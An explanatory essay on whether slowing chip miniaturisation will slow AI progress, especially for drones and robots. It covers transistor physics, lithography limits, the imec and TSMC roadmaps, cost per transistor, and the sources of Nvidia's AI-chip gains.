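# Slowing chip miniaturisation, AI in the physical world, and the cost of staying ahead

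## The argument and the terms it uses

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. Since the 1960s, chipmakers have made computers more powerful largely by shrinking the transistors so that more fit on each chip. This has also helped artificial intelligence (AI), because programs that recognise images, write text or steer a drone need enormous amounts of arithmetic, and better chips can do more of it. Some engineers now think the shrinking is coming to an end, and some people draw conclusions from this about drones, robots and weapons, and about which nations will have the better ones.

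Put in order, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Transistors are near their smallest practical size.
2. The part of AI progress that comes from better hardware will therefore slow down.
3. The slowdown will be worst for machines that act in the physical world, such as drones, robots and guided weapons, because they have to carry their computers with them.
4. A nation facing cheap innovations can still stay ahead by paying for responses that cost more than the innovations do.

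Different people hold different parts of this, often for different reasons, and several of the words in it have more than one meaning.

### Transistors and process nodes

A transistor either lets current pass or blocks it, depending on the voltage applied to a part called the gate. The two states stand for 1 and 0, and a few transistors wired together can carry out a simple logical step, such as giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1. Circuits that add and multiply numbers combine many such steps. Manufacturers make these circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the surface one layer at a time. They then cut the wafer into separate chips.

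A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with a name such as "3 nm" or "2 nm". A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, about the width of five silicon atoms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, the names gave the length of the transistor's gate until around 2000, when physical limits began to make it harder to simply shrink the whole device. Engineers then found other ways to pack circuits more tightly, such as building transistors upwards as well as across the surface. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that marketers kept lowering the number for each new generation, though it no longer stood for any physical distance.

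Working out how tightly a chip is packed requires other measurements. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring gates, and metal pitch is the smallest distance between two parallel wires. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, a chip engineer explains that multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up. The article also reports a proposal by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap for future transistors, to replace node names with a metric that includes both pitches.

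### What Moore claimed

Most discussions of shrinking transistors start from Moore's law, and people use that name for several different claims. The first dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was concerned with how many components a manufacturer ought to put on one chip. Adding components at first makes each of them cheaper, since they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain point the chip becomes so complicated that too many copies come out faulty, and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, some number of components is the cheapest. Moore put it at 50 in 1965 and expected about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make. The cheapest number had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for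 that to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975. (The figure is sixteen yearly doublings of the single transistor of 1959: 2^16 is 65,536.)

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, split the growth into three causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32 times. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the surface to isolation and wiring and more of it to working components. Finer lines, the plainest form of miniaturisation, therefore accounted for five of the sixteen doublings, and cleverness for between six and seven.

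Moore thought the cleverness was nearly used up, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. The Computer History Museum's *1965* also attributes the change partly to his newer data including more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, was the first to call the trend a law, in the early 1970s according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. The museum calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry made it a target for its engineers, though the name suggests a law of physics.

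Most people today know Moore's law as the claim that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This version keeps the pace Moore gave in 1975 but drops his condition about cost. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, a 2023 magazine essay, restores the condition but wrongly dates the two-year doubling to 1965. Penn Engineering's *In Question* uses a looser version, in which processing power doubles every two years, though Moore did not forecast processing power in either paper. Stanford University treats the law as a statement about the falling cost of making a transistor. People often announce that Moore's law is dead, and they may be right about one of these versions and wrong about another.

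### Three things called miniaturisation

"Miniaturisation" can mean making transistors smaller so that more fit into a square millimetre, making each one cheaper, or reducing the electrical energy a chip uses for each arithmetic step. For decades, shrinking transistors also achieved the other two. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller dimensions let a circuit run faster for the same power per unit of area. While node names were still real measurements, engineers could use them to estimate a computation's cost and energy use.

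Transistor density, cost per transistor and energy per switch do not have to improve together. Suppose a new process puts twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size, but the chip costs twice as much to make. Density has doubled, but the cost per transistor has not changed. If each transistor also needs as much energy to switch as before, the chip gives off twice the heat at the same speed. The Belgian research institute imec lists cost alongside physics among the obstacles to further shrinking, and its *Is Moore's law dead?* warns that a smaller chip is no longer always cheaper.

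Energy per operation includes the energy for moving data. Stanford University points out that representing a bit inside a chip takes several orders of magnitude less energy than representing one on the wires that lead to other chips. A processor with very efficient switches can therefore use a lot of power if it has to keep fetching numbers from a separate memory.

The argument about AI shifts from one meaning to another. It opens with a claim about size, but its claim about AI progress depends mostly on price, since developers spend billions of dollars on computing. For a battery-powered drone, energy matters more than size or price. A limit on size would establish the later claims only if price and energy were tied to size, which still needs to be shown.

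### AI chips, training and running

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called parameters. Most of their work consists of multiplying and adding such numbers. These operations are simple and many can take place at once, so an AI chip does a great many in parallel, which an ordinary processor is poorly suited to do. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, gives Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, and engineers rate a chip by how many it can do per second.

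An AI model needs computing at two stages, training and inference. During training, developers feed the model huge sets of text, images or other data, and a program adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model on new input, such as a user's question or a frame from a camera. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on relations with China wrote for Congress, notes that training is often the part of building a model that takes the most computing.

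The Asterisk essay gives a formula for the total number of operations in a training run:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the time that the chips spend on useful arithmetic instead of waiting for data. For example, 10,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second, working for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Smaller transistors most directly affect the third term, the peak speed of each chip. If chips stopped getting faster, a developer could still buy more of them or train for longer, at extra cost, and could try to keep them busier. How much AI progress would slow therefore depends on how far the other terms can increase and on whether chips can get faster without smaller transistors.

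The Asterisk essay is an early and fairly complete statement of the view that AI would slow. It predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in less than a decade and considered how much computing the largest models could then use, allowing for other routes such as stacked chips and special-purpose designs. Tim Dettmers, a professor and AI researcher known for methods that let models work with less precise numbers, makes a more recent and much blunter case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He writes that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully" and that scaling, the practice of getting better models by using more computing, has one or perhaps two years left. His reasons differ somewhat from those of the four-step argument. He says that moving data has become the most demanding part of computing, and that the improvements behind recent chips, such as lower-precision arithmetic, could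 each be made only once. He does not claim that transistors have reached a minimum size.

### Machines that carry their computers

The USCC glossary uses the term embodied AI for systems that sense the physical world and act in it through a machine, such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone or a surgical robot. A chatbot can run in a distant data centre, where the computer's weight does not matter to the user. A drone can also send its pictures to a data centre and wait for instructions, but only while the radio link holds and the delay is acceptable. Otherwise it needs on-board computing, which means a processor inside the machine that runs off the machine's battery and releases its heat there.

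Developers of drones and robots cannot make up for slow progress in chips for long by buying more of them, because every extra chip adds weight and drains the battery. Epoch AI estimates that a single data-centre AI chip draws around 1,000 watts under full load. A 100 watt-hour battery would run such a chip for about six minutes, even if the motors used no power. Ben Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar argument about augmented-reality headsets in the Penn Engineering interview, where he says that wearable devices risk becoming too bulky and too hot if chips stop improving. His point extends naturally to drones and robots. However, it applies much less to training a model than to running one, because training can take place in a data centre and the drone then carries only the trained model.

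Dettmers thinks robots will have limited impact, mainly because data from the physical world costs too much to collect rather than because of chips. Others reject the premise that chip progress is slowing. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects falling chip prices and rising processing power to put capable AI into every drone at low cost.

### Paying more than the rival

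The last step of the argument moves from engineering to economics. A costlier response is one that achieves its aim at a higher price than the rival's own method. The term covers both countermeasures and ways of making something, which are rather different cases.

In the military case, a defender uses expensive weapons against cheap ones. If it fires a $1 million interceptor at a $20,000 drone (again, round numbers for illustration), it spends fifty times what the attacker spent. Analysts call this multiple the cost-exchange ratio. Ferguson regards such spending as a weakness, and complains that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against. According to the four-step argument, a rich enough nation can bear this disadvantage and still keep its lead.

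In the industrial case, a country makes good chips at a higher cost than its rival. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States and several of its allies restrict exports of these machines. According to the USCC glossary, chipmakers cannot convert older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light of longer wavelength, into the newer kind. A country without the newer machines can still try to make comparable chips with the older ones and accept a higher cost for each chip that works. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has its AI chips made through a separate manufacturing chain for similar reasons. The country that pays extra in this case is usually trying to catch up, while the defender with the costly interceptor may well be the leading power, so success in one case would tell us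 little about the other.

The claim that a nation can buy its way ahead also doesn't follow from the earlier parts of the argument. Even if transistors have stopped shrinking, AI has slowed and drones have gained least of all, cheap drones with simple guidance could still arrive in such numbers that the defender runs out of interceptors or money. If chips instead keep improving as fast as ever, a wealthy state might still outspend its rivals comfortably, provided that what it protects is worth enough and its factories can keep up. A hardware stall may give the defender time, because the attacker's cheap weapons may stop improving. But the defender's own electronics would stall too, and the price of a drone depends on motors, airframes, explosives and labour as well as its processor. Whether paying more can work depends on what each side spends, how many weapons it can make, what the damage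 would cost if the defence failed, and how long the defender's budget will last.

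## Why transistors are becoming hard to shrink

The claim that transistors are near their smallest practical size rests on several limits. Electrons leak through very short transistors, heat keeps the operating voltage from falling much further, printing machines can only draw lines so fine, and each further reduction in size costs more. Chipmakers ran into some of these limits about twenty years ago and have found ways around others.

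### Leakage and tunnelling

In the standard transistor, known as a MOSFET, current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, from a contact called the source to another called the drain. The gate lies alongside the channel, with a thin insulating layer in between. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier stops nearly all electrons from leaving the source. Changing the gate voltage lowers the barrier and lets current through. Any current that still flows when the transistor is off is called leakage. It wastes power, and too much of it makes 0s and 1s in the circuit indistinguishable.

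In a short channel the drain's electric field also lowers the barrier, so the gate loses some of its control. According to *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014), such effects become more visible once the gate is less than 100 nm long. Below about 10 nm a quantum effect called tunnelling makes things considerably worse. An electron has a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and the chance rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues (2025), in *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, give the usual estimate of that chance, T:

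T ≈ exp[ −(2/ħ) ∫ √(2m(U − E)) dx ]

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m is the effective mass of an electron in silicon, and U − E is the height of the barrier above the electron's energy. The integral runs along the length of the channel. For illustration, they use an effective mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron and a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts. If the barrier's height is uniform, the chance of tunnelling is about 2 in 100 trillion for a 10 nm channel, 1 in 7 million for 5 nm and 1 in 13,000 for 3 nm. Shortening the channel by 1 nm multiplies the chance by about 24. Barriers in real transistors have a different shape, so these figures illustrate how steeply tunnelling rises but can't be used to find the length at which it becomes intolerable.

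Estimates of that length differ. An older analysis, *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors*, found that silicon logic could work with channels as short as about 10 nm, while Bharadwaj and colleagues expect direct tunnelling from source to drain to set in below 5 nm. Some physicists have put the minimum at 1.2 nm. *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020) argues that this is much too low, because the drain voltage reshapes the barrier so that electrons need to tunnel through only part of the channel. The same paper gives about 10 nm as the length of channels at the time. If the practical limit lies between 5 and 10 nm, channels can shrink by at most another factor of two. The channels in "2 nm" chips are much longer than 2 nm.

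Tunnelling has threatened to stop progress before, when the layer between the gate and the channel became so thin that electrons leaked through it. Chipmakers replaced the silicon dioxide in that layer with hafnium oxide, which gives the gate the same control from a thicker layer. There is no equally simple substitution for the channel, because its length is what engineers want to reduce.

### The limit on voltage

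Even without tunnelling a transistor would leak, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to climb over the barrier. Engineers describe this with the subthreshold swing, the change in gate voltage that it takes to change the current tenfold while the transistor is still below its switching-on point:

subthreshold swing = ln(10) × (kT/e) × (1 + C_dep/C_ox)

The term kT/e is the thermal voltage, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and e the charge of an electron. At room temperature it is about 26 millivolts. The last bracket compares two capacitances and describes how much the rest of the silicon weakens the gate's influence. With a perfect gate the bracket equals 1 and the swing is about 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, the lowest that any design of this kind can reach at room temperature. Bharadwaj and colleagues list 65 to 70 millivolts for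 the best silicon transistors with a gate on three sides, which leaves very little room for improvement.

Changing the channel material does not remove the floor as long as electrons enter the channel by climbing a barrier, according to *Correlated Electron Materials and Field Effect Transistors for Logic* (2012). Bharadwaj and colleagues argue for replacing silicon with carbon nanotubes, but the experimental nanotube transistors in their comparison have swings of 73 to 94 millivolts, worse than silicon's.

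The floor matters because it limits how low the supply voltage can go. If the current in the off state has to be 100,000 times smaller than at the switching-on point, the gate voltage must change by at least 300 millivolts (five times 60), and the transistor needs some further voltage to carry a useful current. A designer can lower the switching-on point and run the chip at a lower voltage, but leakage then rises, as *An Improved Physics Based Numerical Model of Tunnel FET* (2020) sets out. Lowering the switching-on point by 60 millivolts multiplies leakage by ten. If leakage had accounted for 5 per cent of a chip's power, it would then take half as much power as the whole chip used before, probably far more than the lower voltage saves. Chips also run hot, which raises the floor to about 71 millivolts at 87 °C.

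To get below the floor, a transistor has to let electrons into the channel differently or amplify the effect of the gate. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025) proposes using memory effects inside very small transistors. The proposal is theoretical, and a manufacturer would still have to make billions of such devices that behave alike, so the floor still applies to transistors in production. This floor is separate from the minimum energy of computation, which is far lower.

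### The end of Dennard scaling

The voltage floor explains why smaller transistors stopped bringing such large savings in energy. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of transistors that switch in each cycle. Capacitance is the charge each switch moves per volt, and frequency is the number of cycles per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter, by reducing its voltage in proportion to its dimensions.

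If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Capacitance and voltage each fall by the same factor, and the chip can run 1.4 times as fast. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, each transistor uses about half as much power, even at the higher speed. The chip then gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before while doing about 2.8 times as much switching. For some decades, each new generation of chips brought these gains.

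If the voltage stays fixed instead, the fall in capacitance and the rise in frequency cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before and the chip gives off twice the heat. Even if the designer gives up the extra speed, the heat rises by 40 per cent.

*A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to around 2005 and identifies it as the cause of the "power wall" that stopped clock speeds from rising as they had. Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helped until the cores together produced too much heat to all run at full speed at once. Engineers call the part of a chip that must stay idle for this reason "dark silicon".

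Transistors kept getting smaller for two decades after that, but the easy gains in clock speed and heat had already ended. Since 2005, energy savings have had to come from better gates, lower capacitance, better circuit design and the small voltage reductions still possible.

### What the machines can print

Lithography has a limit of its own. The machine maker ASML uses a version of the Rayleigh criterion, a rule from optics:

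smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in an evenly spaced pattern. The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the light-sensitive coating and the shape of the illumination, and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Current machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, and a newer type, High-NA, has 0.55. The table compares the theoretical limits with the resolutions in Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026).

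| Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Resolution of the machines | k1 that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| 0.55 (High-NA) | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |
| 0.75 (proposed) | 4.5 nm | not built | – |

Metal wires are harder for these machines to print than gates. Today's gate pitch is about 48 nm, so the half-pitch is 24 nm, which either machine can print easily. Always Be Curious gives a metal pitch of 22 nm for the 2 nm generation, and that half-pitch of 11 nm is finer than a 0.33 machine can print in one exposure. A chipmaker can split the pattern over several exposures, as Chinese companies without EUV machines also do, but each exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment. Imec expects a metal pitch of 12 to 16 nm by 2038, which is at or beyond what High-NA can print in one exposure.

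Narrow wires also conduct badly. The resistance of copper rises steeply in wires less than 100 nm across, and the thinnest are now well below 20 nm. In *Clash of the Foundries*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Koch (2024) write that wires have become harder to shrink than transistors and that most EUV printing is used for the wires and their connections.

### imec's forecast to 2038

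imec does research for most of the large chipmakers and publishes a roadmap of the process nodes it expects. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. In node names "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 follows N2 as "1.4 nm" would follow "2 nm". Designers build chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a logical step. All the cells in a row have the same height, while their width is some multiple of the gate pitch. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height therefore gives a unit of area, and the last two columns follow from it.

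| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | in production | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 3.2 |

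TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the largest maker of chips designed by other firms, began volume production of N2 in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Counting from that year, the footprint falls about 3.2-fold in thirteen years, so density doubles every seven to eight years. Doubling every two years would increase density about 90-fold over the same period.

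Most of the gain in density comes from shorter cells. The cell height shrinks by a factor of 2.6 over the whole period, while the gate pitch shrinks by a factor of only 1.2 and stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5. Imec expects miniaturisation, in the narrow sense of placing gates closer together, to almost stop around 2030, but it expects density to keep rising.

Pitch times height is only a proxy, because real cells differ in width, and memory and wiring do not shrink in proportion to logic. Products also depart from the roadmap. For example, Intel's 18A process, a rival to N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of at least 160 nm, so its unit of area is about a quarter larger than that of imec's N2. More importantly, everything after N2 is a forecast, and from A7 onwards it relies on a kind of transistor that nobody yet makes in volume. If that transistor failed and nothing replaced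 it, the roadmap would stop at A10, with about one and a half times today's density.

### More circuits without smaller gates

Some of the gain comes from changing the transistor's shape. In the 2010s chipmakers moved from flat transistors to fins, thin upright walls of silicon with the gate on three sides. In the nanosheet transistors of the N2 generation, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one. This reduces leakage and lets more current flow through a given area of chip. Designers can also choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones to save power. A transistor that carries enough current in less space allows a shorter cell, even if the gates are no closer together.

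Engineers measure the height of a cell in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across it. imec expects cells to go from six tracks at N2 to three at A3. The wires that deliver power take up part of a cell's height, but manufacturers can put them on the other side of the wafer. In current chips, power may have to pass through 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches the transistors. With backside power delivery, it comes from underneath through fewer and thicker wires. Patel and Koch estimate that this reduces power use by roughly 15 to 20 per cent in fast designs. In the most ambitious version, which connects the power wires to the bottom of each transistor, a cell could in theory shrink by about a quarter. Chips become harder to make, because manufacturers have to thin the wafer, align new features with ones already on the front, and add up to 20 per cent more layers.

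imec's forecast for the 2030s depends on the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits pair two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and another that conducts when it is low. Today the two sit side by side. A CFET puts one on top of the other, so the pair takes up much less of the surface. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments have shown logic circuits shrinking by 30 to 50 per cent. imec expects CFETs to enter production around A7, in 2033.

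Chipmakers can gain from stacking two transistors in this way only once. Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at imec, write in *CMOS 2.0* that the CFET will probably be the last silicon transistor to shrink in the usual way, and that they know of no later design that looks able to keep up the pace. They consider nanotubes and channels a few atoms thick possible but unproven. They propose stacking whole layers of circuitry, each made by the process that suits its job. Manufacturers can already bond wafers with connections as little as 400 nm apart. The group has an interest in layer stacking because imec develops it, but that also makes their pessimism about the transistor itself more telling.

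Heat limits how far stacking can go. If one layer of circuitry gives off 50 watts per square centimetre, two stacked layers give off 100 watts through the same area, and heat from the layer further from the cooler has to pass through the other. Stacking saves energy by shortening some wires, but it does little to reduce the energy each transistor needs to switch. A hotter chip also leaks more current, which produces more heat. Brunion and colleagues accept that thermal problems could limit their approach, and imec expects local hotspots to get worse. Each added layer therefore brings back the problem that ended Dennard scaling on flat chips. The problem is smallest for memory, which switches rarely compared with logic.

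### TSMC's plans to 2029

TSMC's plans are better evidence than a research forecast because they cover a shorter period and involve commitments to customers, though the performance figures are still the company's claims. The figures here come from TSMC (2026), Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and, for A13's efficiency, Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*. N2P is an improved version of N2.

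| Process | Volume production | Gain in density | Power saved at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 (backside power) | 2027 | 7–10%, whole chip, over N2P | 15–20% |
| N2U | 2028 | 2–3%, logic, over N2P | 8–10% |
| A14 | 2028 | 23%, logic, over N2 | 25–30% |
| A13 | 2029 | 6%, over A14 | about 5% |
| A12 (backside power) | 2029 | not published | not published |

The 23 per cent gain in logic density for A14 is close to the 22 per cent given by the proxy from imec's roadmap. Adding A13 brings the gain to about 30 per cent in four years. At that rate density would take roughly ten years to double, so TSMC's near-term plans are somewhat slower than imec's average.

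The power figures look better. At unchanged speed, a circuit made with A14 uses 25 to 30 per cent less power and takes up about a fifth less area, so the heat per square millimetre falls by roughly 10 per cent. Dennard scaling therefore survives in a weak form, provided that the designer forgoes higher speed. Hardwareluxx also reports a TSMC projection that the energy efficiency of logic for high-performance chips will improve 2.3-fold between N3P, which entered production before N2, and A12. That figure includes gains from both circuit design and manufacturing. If the projection is right, energy efficiency will improve much faster than density.

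None of these processes requires High-NA machines. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in April 2026 that his engineers kept finding ways to shrink circuits without the machines, which he called "very, very expensive". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* puts the price at about $400 million each. High-NA optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction, compared with fourfold in older machines, so a mask of the usual size covers half as much of the wafer in each exposure.

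Intel has made the opposite choice. ASML announced in July that Intel was already using the machines for some layers of processors it ships to customers (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). According to ASML (2026), TSMC said in September that it intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, and the two companies want larger masks ready for production by 2033 to make the machines more productive. TSMC decided to wait because of cost, and its decision is not evidence that finer printing had failed.

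### Does each transistor still get cheaper?

Cost per transistor is the price of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Foundries such as TSMC negotiate wafer prices privately, so outsiders mostly rely on estimates. Density figures, however, show how much the wafer price could rise before transistors stopped getting cheaper. TSMC expects A14 to fit about 20 per cent more transistors onto a typical whole chip than N2. If an A14 wafer costs 10 per cent more and has the same share of working chips, each transistor becomes about 8 per cent cheaper. If it costs 30 per cent more, each becomes about 8 per cent more expensive. A process that doubled the density could absorb a much larger rise in the wafer price.

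The reasons to think transistors no longer get cheaper are that these gains are small and that manufacturing has become much harder. EUV exposures, extra metal layers and backside processing all raise the cost of a wafer, and a new process usually produces more faulty chips at first than an old one. However, A13 reuses designs made for A14, and a process gets cheaper to run as the factory gains experience and pays off its machines. A price comparison made in the first year of production can therefore give a different result from one made five years later. The result also depends on whether the comparison includes the cost of designing the chip, which adds little to the cost of each phone processor when tens of millions are sold, but much more to that of a specialised chip.

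*The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that DRAM, the main memory of computers, has cost about the same per byte for over a decade. Newer processes still make its cells smaller, but each cell costs as much as before because the tall, narrow structures that hold the charge are expensive to etch.

SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip itself, is hard to shrink for a different reason. Each cell stores a bit in two circuits that hold each other's state, and it works reliably only if their transistors match closely. At present sizes, tiny manufacturing differences disturb that match. Logic tolerates them better because each stage restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1. Patel and Koch wrote in 2024 that SRAM cells had hardly shrunk since the 5 nm generation, and they expected nanosheets to bring one improvement and little more after that. TSMC's later figures partly contradict them. Hardwareluxx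 reports SRAM density gains of 6 and 11 per cent over the two steps from N5 to N2, followed by a planned 28 per cent at A14.

TSMC's typical chip is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals and shrink little. If only the logic shrank at A14, the density of the whole chip would rise by about 10 per cent. With the promised gain in SRAM, it would rise by about 19 per cent, close to TSMC's figure of 20. Nearly half of the improvement therefore depends on a memory cell that is not yet in volume production, as does much of the room to charge more per wafer.

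The value of a more expensive transistor depends on the customer. A data-centre operator may pay more for a chip that uses a quarter less electricity. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC treats cost as less important for its AI processes, while backside power may be too expensive for phones. TSMC also plans cheaper variants of its existing processes for customers who care most about price. These customers may stay on an older generation for longer, even as the newest one improves.

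## How AI chips improved faster than transistors shrank

On imec's roadmap, transistor density takes seven to eight years to double. AI chips have improved much faster, and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has explained how in a series of talks. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) compares the peak speeds of two Nvidia chips when running AI models. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the B200 of 2024 can perform 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times as many. He attributes only a factor of three of that increase to the manufacturing process.

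However, the K20X's figure is for operations on 32-bit numbers, while the B200's is for operations on 4-bit numbers and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The comparison is fair only to the extent that AI models work well with such low-precision numbers.

### The five factors

| Factor | Gain | Doublings | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 5.0 | 4-bit numbers replaced 32-bit ones |
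| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | One instruction starts a whole matrix multiplication |
| Process | 3 | 1.6 | 28 nm to 4 nm |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | The chip skips half of the multiplications |
| Die size | 2 | 1.0 | Two pieces of silicon act as one chip |
| Product | 4,800 | 12.2 | |

The product is within 6 per cent of the ratio between the two speeds. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives an earlier version of the list, ending with Nvidia's H100. Its factors multiply to 1,000 (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2), and the H100 is about 1,000 times as fast as the K20X. The B200 is five times as fast as the H100, and comparing the two lists shows why. Shorter numbers account for a factor of two, the second piece of silicon for another two, and the process for only 1.2.

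Shorter numbers save energy because long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy to about a quarter. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, counts a fourfold gain for the step from 32 to 16 bits, another for the step to 8 and almost another for the step to 4. Multiplied together, these gains come to nearly 64, but his total is 32. The lower figure is consistent with the B200's rated speeds, since the chip does only twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones.

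Four bits can represent only 16 values. Most parameters in a trained network lie close to zero and a few lie far away, so if the 16 values were spread evenly over the whole range, most of them would rarely be used. A designer can instead cut the range short and round the outliers to its ends. This makes the outliers less accurate but the rest much more accurate. With the best cut-off, according to Dally, four bits do almost as well as six. Nvidia's 4-bit format also gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number and brings the total to 4.5 bits.

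Complex instructions reduce the energy a GPU uses to prepare for each operation. Before it can multiply, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. On an older 45 nm process this took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and one addition together took only 1.5, so each operation used about 16 picojoules in total. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which takes 128 operations. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so each operation uses about 1.1 picojoules. That is a 14-fold saving, reasonably close to the 12.5 in the table. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions "tensor cores".

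Developers can set many of a network's parameters to zero with little loss of accuracy, a technique called sparsity. Hardware can't easily exploit zeros in random places, so Nvidia's chips since the A100 of 2020 use a fixed pattern, with two zeros in every group of four parameters. The chips skip the zeros, and Nvidia counts the skipped work towards their advertised peak speed. Developers who have not pruned their models in this way get half that speed.

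The last factor is more silicon. A die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and the largest die that lithography machines can print is a little over 800 square millimetres. The B200 joins two dies of about that size, and Dally said of this step that "we kind of cheated a little bit".

The table also leaves out power. Dally puts the gain in operations per joule at 1,250 times, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. It has two dies instead of one, and each draws about twice as much power as the K20X's die. For a machine with a fixed power supply, the gain in operations per joule is the more relevant figure.

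### How much credit shrinking deserves

Dally derived the factor of three from performance per watt. He observed that the names "28 nm" and "4 nm" suggest a sevenfold improvement, while the metal pitch shrank by a factor of slightly less than three. But wires that are almost three times closer together in both directions leave room for almost nine times as many circuits in the same area.

The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, 29 times as many. The B200 has nearly three times as much silicon, so transistor density rose about tenfold. Nvidia needed the extra transistors because a tensor core consists of many multipliers side by side.

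Suppose Nvidia had built the B200 at 28 nm, with the same design ideas, silicon area and power. By Dally's figure, each operation would take three times as much energy, so the chip could run at only a third of the speed. Only about a tenth of the transistors would fit, which might reduce the speed to a tenth. Shrinking transistors therefore accounts for a three- to tenfold increase in speed, depending on whether power or space is the tighter limit.

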